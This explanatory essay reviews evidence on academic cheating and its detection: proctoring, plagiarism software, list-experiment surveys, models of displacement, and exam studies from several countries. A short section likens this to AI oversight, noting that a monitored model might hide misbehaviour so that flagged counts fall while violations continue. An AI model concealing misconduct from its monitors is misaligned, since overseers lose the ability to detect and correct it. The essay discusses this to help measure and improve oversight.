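# Exam proctoring, plagiarism detection and the concealment of cheating: the evidence and its bearing on AI oversight

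## How schools watch for cheating, and how anyone knows whether it works

Academic surveillance is the set of methods schools and universities use to prevent cheating and catch students who cheat, including invigilators in exam halls, webcams in students' bedrooms and software that checks essays. People disagree about how much good it does, because students who expect to be watched may stop cheating or may hide it better. Developers of AI models now face a similar question, because the systems they monitor may also behave differently when watched.

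### The main kinds of surveillance

Proctoring means supervising people while they take an exam. Traditionally, staff watch students in the exam room. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* describes remote proctoring, in which a person watches the webcam feed, live or afterwards, or an AI system scans it and flags possible cheating.

Schools check work done at home mostly by examining the text itself. Text-matching software compares a submitted text with a database and reports overlapping passages. It finds little in contract cheating, where a student submits new work written by someone else. An AI-text detector estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, but it gives staff no copied source to compare with the essay. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at UC Berkeley, told Maya L. Kapoor in an interview for the university that proving AI use can take staff much longer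 than proving plagiarism. Some teachers therefore also ask for records of the writing process, such as drafts and edit histories.

### Deterrence, detection, displacement and concealment

Suppose a parent checks the biscuit tin every evening to see whether a child has taken any. If the child leaves the biscuits alone for fear of trouble, the check has worked by deterrence, a fall in misconduct because people expect to be caught or punished. If the child takes two and the parent notices the gap, the check has worked by detection. If the child turns to the chocolate in a cupboard that nobody checks, the result is displacement, a move from a watched form of misconduct to another form, time or place with less watching. If the child keeps eating biscuits but spreads out the rest so that the tin looks full, the result is concealment, which means continuing the same misconduct while removing the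 signs an overseer looks for.

Once a university buys text-matching software, a student who used to copy from websites may write the essay honestly, keep copying and get caught, pay someone else to write it, or copy in a form that no longer produces a match.

The trouble is that a tin that looks full every evening fits an honest child and a careful one equally well. Successful cheating leaves no record, so a fall in detected cases can mean less cheating or better hiding. Two terms make the point exact. Sensitivity is the share of actual violations that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. If *N* students hand in work, *C* of them cheat, the sensitivity is *s* and the false positive rate is *f*, the expected number of flags is

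*F* = *C* × *s* + (*N* − *C*) × *f*

A hypothetical university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them dishonest, with a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 40 dishonest essays and 9 honest ones, 49 in all. The next year it checks another 1,000 and flags 29. The number of dishonest essays may have fallen to about 49, or it may still be 100 and sensitivity may have fallen to 20%. The university can't tell which happened, because it knows only how many essays it flagged (*F*) and how many it checked (*N*).

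Counts of proven cases share this weakness, and they also depend on whether teachers report what they suspect. Denkin (2024), in *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, compared a survey of teachers in one department at Uppsala University with the university's investigations from 2004 to 2023 and found that the teachers' impressions matched the trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases teachers notice shape both their impressions and the statistics.

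### Comparing watched and unwatched work

Researchers can work around the missing record by comparing scores with and without supervision. If people score higher without it, cheating may explain the difference. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* summarises a meta-analysis of 49 studies published between 2001 and 2017. On average, unsupervised test takers scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher, equivalent to three points on an IQ scale. The studies did not report whether the tests measured the same thing in both settings, so some of the gap could have a cause other than cheating.

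Researchers disagree about how to read such a gap. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, studied nearly 2,000 students whom the pandemic moved mid-course from supervised exams to unsupervised online ones in spring 2020. Students who did well in the supervised exams also tended to do well online, with a correlation of 0.59, and Chan and Ahn concluded that the online exams still measured learning. Philip Newton of Swansea University objected that the higher online averages pointed to cheating. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Reply to Newton*, answered that teachers can correct a higher average by moving the grade boundaries, and that what matters is whether the two exams measure learning alike. They also conceded that "practically everyone cheats" was a possible reading of their data. If cheating added ten points to every online score,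 the average would rise by ten but the correlation would not change.

Those exams predate ChatGPT. A more recent case, from an economics class at Brown University, looks very different. In 2026 Roberto Serrano let the class take its midterm at home, and the average was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 to 80 in the past. Serrano then announced that the final would be in person, and the average fell to 48, according to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*. A drop that large is hard to explain without cheating, and Serrano estimates that at least 50 students cheated. But the two exams had different questions, and students had unlimited time for the one at home. Eighteen students also dropped the course, and nine more skipped the final. Of those 27, 22 had perfect midterm scores, so the comparison leaves out many of the students whose scores were most suspect.

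A stronger design is to look for a change only where AI could have caused one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how long students took on word problems, which AI handles well, and on graph-based problems, which it handled less well. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students sped up by a total of 11.6% on the word problems relative to the graph-based ones. The difference did not change under proctoring.

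Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, applied similar reasoning to about 507,000 course enrolments at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabuses published just before ChatGPT appeared to measure how much writing and coding each of 319 courses required. In the courses more exposed to AI, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after 2022. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, which makes better learning a less likely explanation, because better learning should also improve results in supervised exams. Courses with many oral presentations did not show this effect.

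Both studies are good evidence that students have AI do unsupervised work for them, but neither can show which students did so, and neither separates forbidden use from permitted use. The Texas university had no central rule on AI, so some of the AI use Chirikov measured may not have broken any rule.

Other methods look for one particular offence. In an exam hall, researchers can check whether students who sat side by side share more wrong answers than students who sat apart. An excess suggests copying between neighbours, but this check misses students who use hidden notes. Researchers can also ask some volunteers to cheat and count how many of them the proctors flag. Since the researchers know who cheated, they can calculate sensitivity and the false positive rate directly. However, they can't reproduce the motive to hide, because a volunteer who cheats on request risks nothing and may conceal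 it less carefully than a student who faces expulsion.

### Asking the students

Self-report surveys are cheap and pick up cheating that no overseer noticed, but students may not admit to cheating. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), which surveyed 1,003 US college students and two groups at Dartmouth College, gives some idea of the size of this problem. In the national sample, only 8% said that they paste AI text into assignments with little editing, while 50% said that their peers do. For solving problem sets without trying to understand the answers, the figures were 11% and 49%.

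*Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the researchers think unadmitted cheating partly explains the gap between what students say about themselves and what they say about their peers. The researchers also allow that students may overestimate how often others cheat, or may describe the worst thing they have seen anyone do. To support the explanation that some students hide their cheating, they point out that the gap shrinks or disappears for some harmless uses. For example, 61% said they ask AI to explain difficult concepts, and 58% said their peers do. Still, a dozen students could truthfully report the same peer for pasting text, so the 50% figure does not estimate how many students cheat.

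Self-report also does badly at identifying individual cheaters. Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm gave 315 people an unsupervised online knowledge test, then tested them again in a supervised laboratory. Self-report measures did not predict who had cheated. Test data and behavioural traces from the online session predicted it better.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people admit to something without anyone learning which of them admitted it. Chirikov, René Kizilcec and colleagues used one in a study that *Science* published in May 2026. It is the largest study so far of how undergraduates use AI, with about 95,500 respondents at 20 US public research universities.

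The researcher first divides the respondents into two groups at random. One group receives a short list of harmless statements. The other receives the same list with one sensitive statement added, which in this study concerned submitting AI-generated content as one's own work while knowing that this might not be allowed. Everybody then reports how many of the statements are true of them, and never which ones. Because chance alone formed the groups, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages. Whatever difference remains is the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies:

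estimated share = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

Averages of 1.89 and 1.80, for example, would give 9%.

The study's headline estimate for cheating with AI is 9%. Published accounts differ on whether that means 9% of all students or, as Kapoor has it, 9% of those who used AI. The estimate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that the team does not know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

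A smaller study shows what the method adds to a direct question. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. Their four harmless statements included having received a top mark and intending to take a summer course. Students given the short list said that an average of 1.821 statements applied to them, while those whose list also included a statement about cheating with ChatGPT averaged 2.058. The difference gives an estimate that 23.7% had cheated this way. When the researchers asked the short-list group directly, 9.6% said they had. Oddly, the same students were open about their future plans, with 22.5% saying directly that they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, almost identical to the list estimate.

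Anonymity makes the estimates noisy, because each respondent's answer also depends on four irrelevant statements. The Vietnamese estimate has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Estimates for small subgroups are even less precise. Nguyen and Goto put cheating at about 33% among women in the later years of study and 43 points lower among newly enrolled women, which implies an impossible rate of about minus 10%. Larger samples reduce the noise, which gives the *Science* study an advantage. With answers as scattered as those in Vietnam, its 95,500 respondents would bring the standard error below one point.

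Surveying more people does not correct the errors that arise when respondents miscount. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, ran a list experiment with British students and obtained an estimate of 21.9%, compared with 8.9% from a direct question. In his pilot, many participants misread a practice list and entered the number of the true statement instead of the number of true statements, so he reworded the instructions before the main survey. Careless answers can also inflate an estimate. In a survey with four harmless statements, people who pick a number at random will average 2 on the list without the cheating statement, where answers run from 0 to 4, and 2.5 on the list with it, where they run from 0 to 5. If a tenth of respondents did this, their answers would add five percentage points to the estimate even if none of them had cheated.

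Secrecy also fails at the ends of the scale. If every statement on the long list is true of a respondent, an honest answer reveals the secret, so the respondent may lie. Newton addressed this by merging the answers "0" and "7" into one option.

Students differ on what counts as cheating, and no rule for counting their answers can resolve that. Newton did not define the word, and 9.4% of those he asked directly said that they had used AI tools but did not know whether it was cheating. One student who had AI turn research notes into a first draft called it cheating, while another who had ChatGPT write an essay plan said it was not.

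The *Science* study used a more specific statement, about "submitting AI-generated content". Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University argue in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026) that this wording covers essays and reports but leaves out using AI to answer questions with a single correct answer. Large biology courses rely on such questions, so the low figure for biology students, 5%, may reflect the wording more than their honesty. Chirikov himself calls the numbers conservative, because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed.

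The numbers are also old, since the team collected its data in the spring of 2024. Chirikov says the survey already feels like something "from a past life". Chan and Brownell note that AI chatbots began handling images and audio that May, and that models with much stronger reasoning followed in September. Students also use AI more now. Almost 40% of those in the *Science* study used it at least monthly, while Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon cite a more recent national figure of 57% who use it weekly. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of undergraduates in Britain had used AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier, and that the share who put AI text directly into such work had risen from 3% to 12%. The 9% is therefore best read as a low estimate for one kind of cheating in early 2024.

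### The same difficulty in AI oversight

People who oversee AI models work with the same equation. They use a monitor, a person or program that reads a model's actions, outputs or reasoning to find misbehaviour, and count what it flags. If the count falls after a round of training, the model may be misbehaving less, or it may be misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. The model's own account of its conduct is a form of self-report. Developers can plant known violations to measure a monitor's sensitivity, much as researchers stage cheating in an exam, but they have to ask whether the planted violations resemble those of a model trying to avoid notice.

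## When watching deters cheating and when it moves it elsewhere: a simple model

Whether a new check stops students from cheating or sends them to another method depends partly on how much effort and risk the other method involves. Economists have a standard way to analyse such choices. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in some other way. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment and a catch-all term for everything else. That term includes "willingness to commit an illegal act" and the risks and penalties of competing offences, so the theory allowed from the start for offenders who switch from one offence to another.

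### The choice between methods

Suppose a student can cheat by several methods. Method *k* is worth

*B* − *pₖF* − *cₖ* − *m*

Here *B* is the gain from cheating, such as a better grade and the time saved, *pₖ* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty, *cₖ* is the money and effort the method takes, and *m* is the student's own reluctance to cheat. Honesty is worth 0. The student picks the method worth most and cheats only if it is worth more than 0.

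Suppose, for example, that *B* is 10, *F* is 20, and *m* is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the students. They can copy from a website (*p* = 0.1, *c* = 1) or pay a writer (*p* = 0.02, *c* = 5). Leaving reluctance aside, copying is worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and paying is worth 10 − 0.4 − 5 = 4.6, so nobody pays. The 70% of students with *m* below 7 copy, and a tenth of them get caught, so the university catches 7% of all students.

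The university now buys text-matching software, which raises the chance of catching a copier to 0.6. Copying is now worth 10 − 12 − 1 = −3, so students stop doing it. Paying a writer is still worth 4.6, so 46% of students do that, and 0.92% of all students get caught. Cheating has fallen by a third, but caught cases have fallen by 87%, so a university that judged the software by its case numbers would think it had nearly eliminated cheating.

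Displacement in this example is partial. Of every 70 students who used to copy, 46 switch to another way of cheating and 24 stop cheating. Those who stop are reluctant enough that cheating was worthwhile to them only while it was easy.

| Invented scenario | Copying is worth, before *m* | Paying is worth, before *m* | Students who cheat | Students who get caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks on copying (*p* = 0.1) | 7 | 4.6 | 70%, by copying | 7% |
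| Moderate checks (*p* = 0.2) | 5 | 4.6 | 50%, by copying | 10% |
| Strict checks (*p* = 0.6) | −3 | 4.6 | 46%, by paying | 0.92% |
| Strict checks, cheap writers (*c* = 0.5) | −3 | 9.1 | 91%, by paying | 1.8% |
| Few checks, cheap writers | 7 | 9.1 | 91%, by paying | 1.8% |

Moderate checks cut cheating from 70% to 50%, but caught cases rise from 7% to 10%, which could make cheating look like a growing problem. Once the chance of catching a copier passes 0.22, everyone who still cheats prefers paying for work to copying. Stricter checks on copying then don't reduce cheating further, and it stays at 46% whether the chance is 0.25 or 0.6.

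### Displacement or a cheaper method

If the cost of hiring a writer falls from 5 to 0.5, paying is worth 9.1 and 91% of students cheat. More students now cheat than before the university bought the software, yet the university catches only 1.8% of students instead of 7%.

In the last row of the table, a writer costs 0.5 and paying beats copying even with few checks, so students would have turned to paid writers without the software. This is substitution caused by a cheaper method, whereas in displacement the surveillance causes the switch. In the example, students would pay a writer who costs less than 2.6 even if the university dropped the software. Above that price, they pay only because the software has made copying risky, and they would go back to copying without it.

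In practice the two causes often occur together. *Contract cheating & the market in essays* (Rigby, Burton and colleagues, 2015) gives both as reasons for the growth of contract cheating: text-matching software made copying riskier, and the internet made it much easier to find someone to write an essay. A university that sees more bought essays after it installs the software can't tell from the timing alone which cause was responsible. It would need to compare courses that adopted the software with similar courses that didn't, where students faced the same prices. Substitution should increase bought essays in both groups, while displacement should increase them only where checks became stricter. The same doubt applies to the recent rise in British students who put AI text directly into assessed work, because free chatbots would have cut the cost of having an essay written even if no university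 had checked for copying.

Rigby and colleagues also tested whether students weigh the risk of being caught and the penalty. They asked 90 students at three UK universities to imagine buying an essay for an assignment due within weeks. Each student chose eight times between three essays and buying none. The essays differed in price, grade, the chance of getting caught and the penalty, which was either a zero for the course unit or repeating the year. Half the students chose an essay at least once. A 1-in-100 risk of a zero put these students off about as much as a 1-in-1,000 risk of repeating the year, so they seem to have considered risk and penalty together, as the model assumes. When both were high, the estimated value of an essay was never significantly above zero.

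Expected grades mattered too. Under the mildest conditions, Rigby and colleagues estimate that a willing student who expected a third, the lowest passing grade, would pay £277 for a first. This estimate goes far beyond the data, since no essay on offer cost more than £100. The purchases were also imaginary, so students may have bought more freely than they would with real money. They may instead have bought less freely because academics were running the session.

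### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because sceptics argue that preventing crime in one place merely moves it to another. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) analysed displacement as a decision by the offender. They used "choice-structuring properties" to mean the features of an offence that make it attractive to some people and not to others, such as the skill it requires and its rewards. Offenders are more likely to switch between crimes that share these features.

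In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product to make crime harder or riskier. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises their results. Across about 570 checks for side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and the reverse, a diffusion of benefits in which crime also fell where nobody had targeted it, appeared in 27%. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison, when crime moved to other places, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies of projects in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

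The benefits of a new measure can spread beyond what it covers because offenders do not know how far it reaches. Suppose the students in the example believe that the software catches one bought essay in ten, when the true figure is one in fifty. Buying an essay then seems worth 3 instead of 4.6, and 30% of students cheat instead of 46%. The university gets this extra deterrence without improving the software, but may lose it once students learn that their friends' bought essays passed.

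However, the overall averages are a poor guide to cheating. Nearly half of the checks were for crime moving to other places, and benefits spread in 37% of those. A student who stops copying and hires a writer instead changes the offence or the tactic. In the 189 checks for those two kinds of change, displacement appeared in 25% and diffusion of benefits in only 15%. Just 49 of the 189 were for a change of tactic.

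According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and many of the studies had designs too weak to establish it. The review also left out projects that relied mainly on targeted police tactics, which are the nearest equivalent to proctoring. The Center cites a separate review of policing at crime hot spots, in which none of five studies found substantial immediate displacement to the surrounding streets. But it warns that researchers may miss offenders who switch to crimes that are harder to detect. Students who respond to text-matching software by hiring a writer make this kind of switch, so the 26% figure can't serve as an estimate of how often cheating moves.

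According to the Center, whether displacement happens depends on how motivated offenders are, which other methods they know and what opportunities are close by. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to cross town because the local supermarket has improved its security, while someone stealing to pay for drugs will probably look for another target.

Much cheating seems closer to the casual kind. In *Crime in the Classroom*, Bunn, Caudill and Gropper (1992) surveyed 476 students in economics courses at Auburn University. Of these, 358 said the cheating they had seen was generally done in panic, and 110 said it was planned. Students who panic the night before a deadline have little time to hire a writer, and many sellers charge extra for speed, so watching is more likely to deter them. But unlike a shoplifter, who can leave the shop with nothing, a student who hands in nothing fails the assignment.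 A hidden method that is cheap and instant, such as a chatbot, also suits a student who panics.

### Reluctance, perceived risk and norms

The example produced partial displacement because reluctance was evenly spread, but real students may be more divided. In the experiment by Rigby and colleagues, 45 of the 90 students refused every essay and seven bought one every time. At an invented university, half the students would never cheat and the other half have no reluctance at all. At first, 50% copy and 5% get caught. After the university installs the software, the same 50% pay writers instead and 1% get caught. Caught cases fall by 80%, although just as many students cheat. Real students probably fall somewhere between these two examples, since 38 of the 90 bought on some occasions and refused on others.

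Students may also be more reluctant to use some methods of cheating than others. Rigby and colleagues suggest that students could find it harder to think well of themselves if they buy an essay than if they copy a few passages. If so, fewer students would switch to buying essays than the example implies.

Students also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Becker did not assume perfect knowledge. At Auburn, 239 students admitted to having cheated and only 17 said they had ever been caught, but half of all respondents had seen someone else get caught. Bunn and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing this deterred them. Students who expected a harsh penalty were also not significantly less likely to have cheated. The model can explain the penalty result, because if students think the chance of getting caught is 2%, doubling the penalty from 20 to 40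 lowers the value of cheating by only 0.4.

Other students' behavior was much more strongly associated with cheating. Students who had seen someone cheat were 41 percentage points more likely to have cheated themselves, other things equal. Seeing others cheat could make students less reluctant to do it, or make getting caught seem unlikely. But cheaters may also notice cheating more or have friends who cheat, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. If seeing cheating does make students more willing to cheat, moving it from exam halls to bought essays might make the remaining students more honest, because they can see copying in an exam hall but usually can't see that someone has bought an essay.

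The model also assumes that students know when they are cheating. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *Rational Ignorance in Education*, tested this with a field experiment in 28 college courses. Students in a randomly chosen half of the courses had to complete an online tutorial about plagiarism before they could submit their papers. They ran 1,259 papers through text-matching software and read the ones with high scores, since many of the matches were properly quoted text. In the courses without the tutorial, 3.3% of papers contained plagiarism. The tutorial cut this by about two percentage points, according to The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper.

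A follow-up survey suggests that the tutorial did not work by making students fear detection. J-PAL's *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States* reports that almost all the students who took it answered questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% of the others, but they did not seem to think they were more likely to get caught. Some plagiarism therefore probably comes from not knowing the rules, and schools can reduce it without watching students more closely. But the researchers could detect only text that still matched a source, so while some students may have learned to cite properly, others may have learned to reword what they copied. Students are less likely to have switched to paid writers, since the tutorial gave them no new reason to fear the software.

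Finally, surveillance may change students' reluctance to cheat. They might take honesty more seriously when they see that the university does, or they might resent the distrust and feel less obliged to behave well. If strict checks in the original example lower every student's reluctance by 2, then 66% cheat, and most of the improvement from 70% to 46% disappears. If the checks raise reluctance by 2 instead, 26% cheat. Caught cases fall by more than 80% either way, so researchers need experiments that measure cheating directly to tell the two effects apart, including experiments that try to raise reluctance by having students sign an honesty declaration.

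## Supervision in the exam room

Exam rooms are a good place to run such experiments because the university knows who sat where and keeps every answer. They also give supervisors the most control over what students can do.

An invigilator can spot a phone, a page of notes or a student who keeps leaning towards a neighbour. But one person can't watch two hundred students at once, and a student who glances sideways may only be thinking. A camera makes a recording that staff can check later. It also films the invigilators, which matters in places where they help students cheat. Neither an invigilator nor a camera will catch someone who memorised leaked answers.

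Schools therefore control the room as well as watching it. They assign seats, keep out bags and phones, and may give neighbours different versions of the paper. These measures work even when nobody is looking. For example, a glance at the next desk is of little use if the questions are in a different order. In the choice model, watching makes copying riskier, and these controls make it harder or less rewarding.

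### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Students who copy in a multiple-choice exam also copy their neighbour's mistakes. Suppose two students take an exam of 50 questions with four options each. On every question, each student has a 75% chance of choosing the right answer and chances of 15%, 5% and 5% of choosing each of the wrong ones. If they work independently, the chance that they give the same wrong answer to a question is

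0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.0275

If neither student copies, the two should share about 1.4 wrong answers and 28 right ones over the whole exam. If one copies ten answers from the other, the expected number of shared wrong answers more than doubles, to 3.6, while the expected number of shared right answers rises only to 30. Shared mistakes are therefore much better evidence of copying than shared right answers.

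In *Catching Cheating Students*, the economists Levitt and Lin (2015) applied this reasoning to a science course with 242 students at a leading American university. A single teaching assistant had supervised the third midterm in a nearly full room. Two students reported that others had cheated, nobody confessed, and the professor asked Levitt and Lin to investigate. They used each student's marks in the course to estimate how many answers any two students would share by chance.

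On that midterm, students who sat side by side shared 1.1 more wrong answers than expected, a large excess given that the average pair shared 2.34. Students who sat one behind the other, where copying was difficult, shared no more than usual.

Friends who revise together might also make the same mistakes. To test this, staff let students choose their seats for the final exam, recorded the choices and then moved everyone to random seats. Students who had chosen to sit together but now sat apart did not share unusually many wrong answers, so revising together can't explain the midterm results.

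The new, random neighbours did not share extra mistakes either. Levitt and Lin conclude that at least 10% of the class cheated on the midterm and that cheating almost disappeared on the final. A few neighbours on the final shared unusually many right answers, but if that was cheating, it involved four students.

Identifying who cheated is harder than estimating how much cheating took place. Pairs of students who sat side by side on the midterm were about 62 times as likely as a random pair to be among the 0.1% of pairs with the most unexpected shared mistakes. But the 214 students formed 22,791 pairs, and only about half a percent of those were neighbours, which implies that most of the 23 or so pairs in the top group did not sit side by side. Without a seating plan, staff would have suspected many students who had no chance to copy from each other.

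The professor withheld the grades of the 12 most suspicious students, and four of them confessed, according to Money Talks News' *How Economists Caught Cheating College Students*. None of the 12 complained, although the delay disqualified them from scholarships. The confessions support the method, but without independent evidence about the other eight students, nobody can calculate its false positive rate.

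Levitt told The Harvard Crimson (2015) that he hoped people would see "how easy it is to prevent cheating on exams if you try". But the course's professor had tried several measures at once. The final had random seats, two versions of the paper and four supervisors instead of one. The students also knew that the professor had threatened to bring in experts to catch them. We therefore can't tell from this course which measure reduced cheating the most.

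### Close monitoring and a signed promise

Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, ran a field experiment that tested close monitoring and an honesty declaration separately. They compared the multiple-choice answers of undergraduates who sat side by side with those of undergraduates who did not. In this kind of test, researchers reshuffle the seating plan on paper many times and measure how similar the answers are between students whom each new plan places side by side. If the real neighbours' answers are more alike than those in almost every reshuffled plan, chance is unlikely to explain the similarity.

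Under normal supervision, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs copied. The true figure could be higher, because copying one or two answers barely changes how similar the pair's answers are. Pairs of academically weaker students copied more. Under close monitoring, Cagala and colleagues detected no copying.

This is strong evidence of deterrence, because the researchers used the answer sheets to measure copying, including any that invigilators missed. Some students may have switched to hidden notes, which the comparison would miss, but invigilators who watch closely enough to stop copying also make it riskier to use notes.

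Another group of students signed a declaration that they would not use unauthorised materials or exchange unauthorised help during the exam. Signing doubled cheating compared with the control group. *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes the increase to students of below-average ability.

Cagala and colleagues think the declaration backfired because it weakened the social norm of academic integrity. A student who had assumed almost everyone was honest might wonder why the university needed signatures. If so, the declaration made students less reluctant to cheat.

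The evidence for this explanation comes from additional experiments, so it remains uncertain what the students in the exam were thinking. The 2019 version also allowed for reactance, the urge to do something because someone has restricted it.

A follow-up with almost 700 participants found that signing a commitment made no discernible difference to lying. In the laboratory part of *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024), a computer drew a number from one to six for each participant, who earned €5 for reporting a five and nothing for any other number. Some participants had first signed a statement about ethical behaviour, and others had signed one about rules and possible sanctions. Overall, about 32% lied. Participants more prone to reactance did not respond differently to signing, which counts against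 reactance as an explanation.

The researchers note that students in the exam knew the punishment and expected a high degree of honesty from each other, while participants in the follow-up expected less honesty and were less clear about the punishment. Asking for a signature may do the most damage where people trust each other most. No experiment has tested that directly, so the doubling may be specific to those exams.

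Other trials also had conflicting results. *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomised experiment in which honesty statements did not significantly change exam scores. Fendler, Yates and Godbey, in *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating*, found less copying in a class that signed an honour code than in a control group, although a difference between classes can have other causes. An influential 2012 study claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. Other researchers could not replicate it, and doubts about its data led to its retraction. This evidence gives universities little reason to treat a signature as a substitute for supervision.

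### Cameras in Romania's school-leaving exam

In Romania, students must pass the Baccalaureate, the national school-leaving exam, to enter university. They commonly pooled money to bribe the exam supervisors, who then ignored cheating or helped with it. After the 2010 exam, anti-corruption investigators revealed that teachers had handed out batches of identical answers.

The government responded in 2011 with harsher punishments across the country. Corrupt teachers faced pay cuts or prison, and students caught cheating could not retake the exam for at least a year. The government also urged counties to install cameras in exam centres. That year 25 of the 42 counties did so, and the rest followed in 2012.

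Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017), in *Fighting Corruption in Education*, used this difference in timing to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the punishments. They compared how scores changed in counties with cameras and in counties that did not yet have them. Because the punishments applied everywhere, any extra fall in the counties with cameras should come from the cameras. Counties that installed cameras early had fewer poor students, which could distort the comparison, so Borcan and colleagues adjusted for poverty and allowed scores in each county to follow their own trend.

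The cameras lowered the pass rate by 9.5 percentage points and overall scores by 0.31 standard deviations. They account for about 40% of the fall in scores on the written Romanian language exam between 2010 and 2012.

Scores also fell sharply in counties without cameras in 2011, which suggests that the punishments worked too. This evidence is weaker, because the punishments began everywhere at once and other national changes could have had the same effect. Students in those counties may also have felt more closely watched. The researchers also checked scores on the oral Romanian exam, which covers the same material but no longer counted towards the final grade, so students had little reason to cheat. Those scores did not fall, so students had probably not become worse at Romanian.

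Moldova introduced similar measures one at a time. In 2012 it threatened students and teachers with punishment, and the pass rate fell from above 90% to 88.3%. In 2013 it made cameras compulsory, and the rate fell to 68.3%. The threats may have had little effect because few people believed them, as Moldova had seen nothing like Romania's many corruption trials. Borcan and colleagues conclude that monitoring and punishment work best together, as the choice model predicts.

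They had expected the campaign to help poor students, who could not afford large bribes, but the gap between poor students and the rest widened. The cameras lowered pass rates by 14.3 percentage points among poor students and 8.1 among the rest. Poor students also lost more than better-off students of similar ability.

The likely reason is that the pooled bribes bought lax supervision for the whole room, including students who had paid nothing. Cameras ended this benefit. Richer students could still privately pay an examiner to raise a mark or swap an exam paper, which a camera in the exam room would not record, so bribery may have shifted from the exam to the marking. The researchers had no direct measure of private bribes and could not rule this out, but they think the loss of collective cheating mattered more.

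### Different questions for every student

Indonesia's government took another approach and made shared answers useless. In 2015 its education ministry flagged a third of junior secondary schools for suspicious answer patterns in the national exam. Students had copied from each other or bought answer sheets, and some teachers had supplied answers or corrected students' papers before marking. The ministry then began moving the exam to computers, which gave each student a different selection from a bank of 30,000 questions per subject and marked the answers automatically. Teachers from other schools supervised both the paper and the computer exams, so the new system did not depend on closer supervision.

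*Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) compared schools that switched to computer-based exams in different years with schools that kept paper exams. Average scores fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation, in a school's first year of computer-based exams. The fall depended much more on whether a school's earlier answers had looked suspicious than on whether it already had computers, so unfamiliar technology is unlikely to be the main cause.

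As in Romania, the gap between rich and poor grew. The difference in average scores between schools in the richest and poorest fifths of districts rose from 0.5 to 6.2 points. Since a computer marked the exams, private bribes to examiners can't explain the increase. Cheating had probably hidden a real difference in learning, although students in poorer districts may also have had less practice with computers.

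Answers became less suspicious in the schools that still used paper, which suggests that cheating did not move there. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of a district's schools that used computers, the remaining paper schools gained about one point on the ministry's 100-point integrity index, where higher means less suspicious, and their exam scores fell. Hwa's *Combatting Cheating* gives two possible reasons. Fewer people had a use for leaked answer sheets, so fewer sheets may have circulated. Teachers whose own students could no longer cheat may also have supervised other schools more strictly. Berkhout and colleagues cite a similar result from Italy, where an outside monitor in one classroom also reduced cheating in other classrooms at the same school.

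It is less clear whether students responded by learning more. *From Cheating to Learning* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the Indonesian study, reported that scores recovered within two years, but the 2024 analysis found no improvement within three.

### Cheating that leaves no shared answers

Giving every student different questions also removed the evidence that the ministry had used to find cheating. It could no longer calculate an integrity index for schools that switched to computers, so it set their index to 100. If students at one of these schools had found a new way to cheat, the school would still have had a perfect index.

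Comparisons between neighbours have a similar weakness, because they miss cheating from hidden notes. In Montinari's survey of current and former students, *Cheating in university*, 61% said they had cheated in a written university exam at least once, some with other people and others with forbidden materials.

Retesting students under independent supervision can reveal inflated scores however they were produced, unless the same method also works in the retest. Hwa describes a study by the economist Abhijeet Singh that did this in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Students who took the official exam on paper did significantly better on it than on identical questions in the independent retest. Students who took the official exam on tablets, which outside staff brought to the school and supervised, scored about the same in both.

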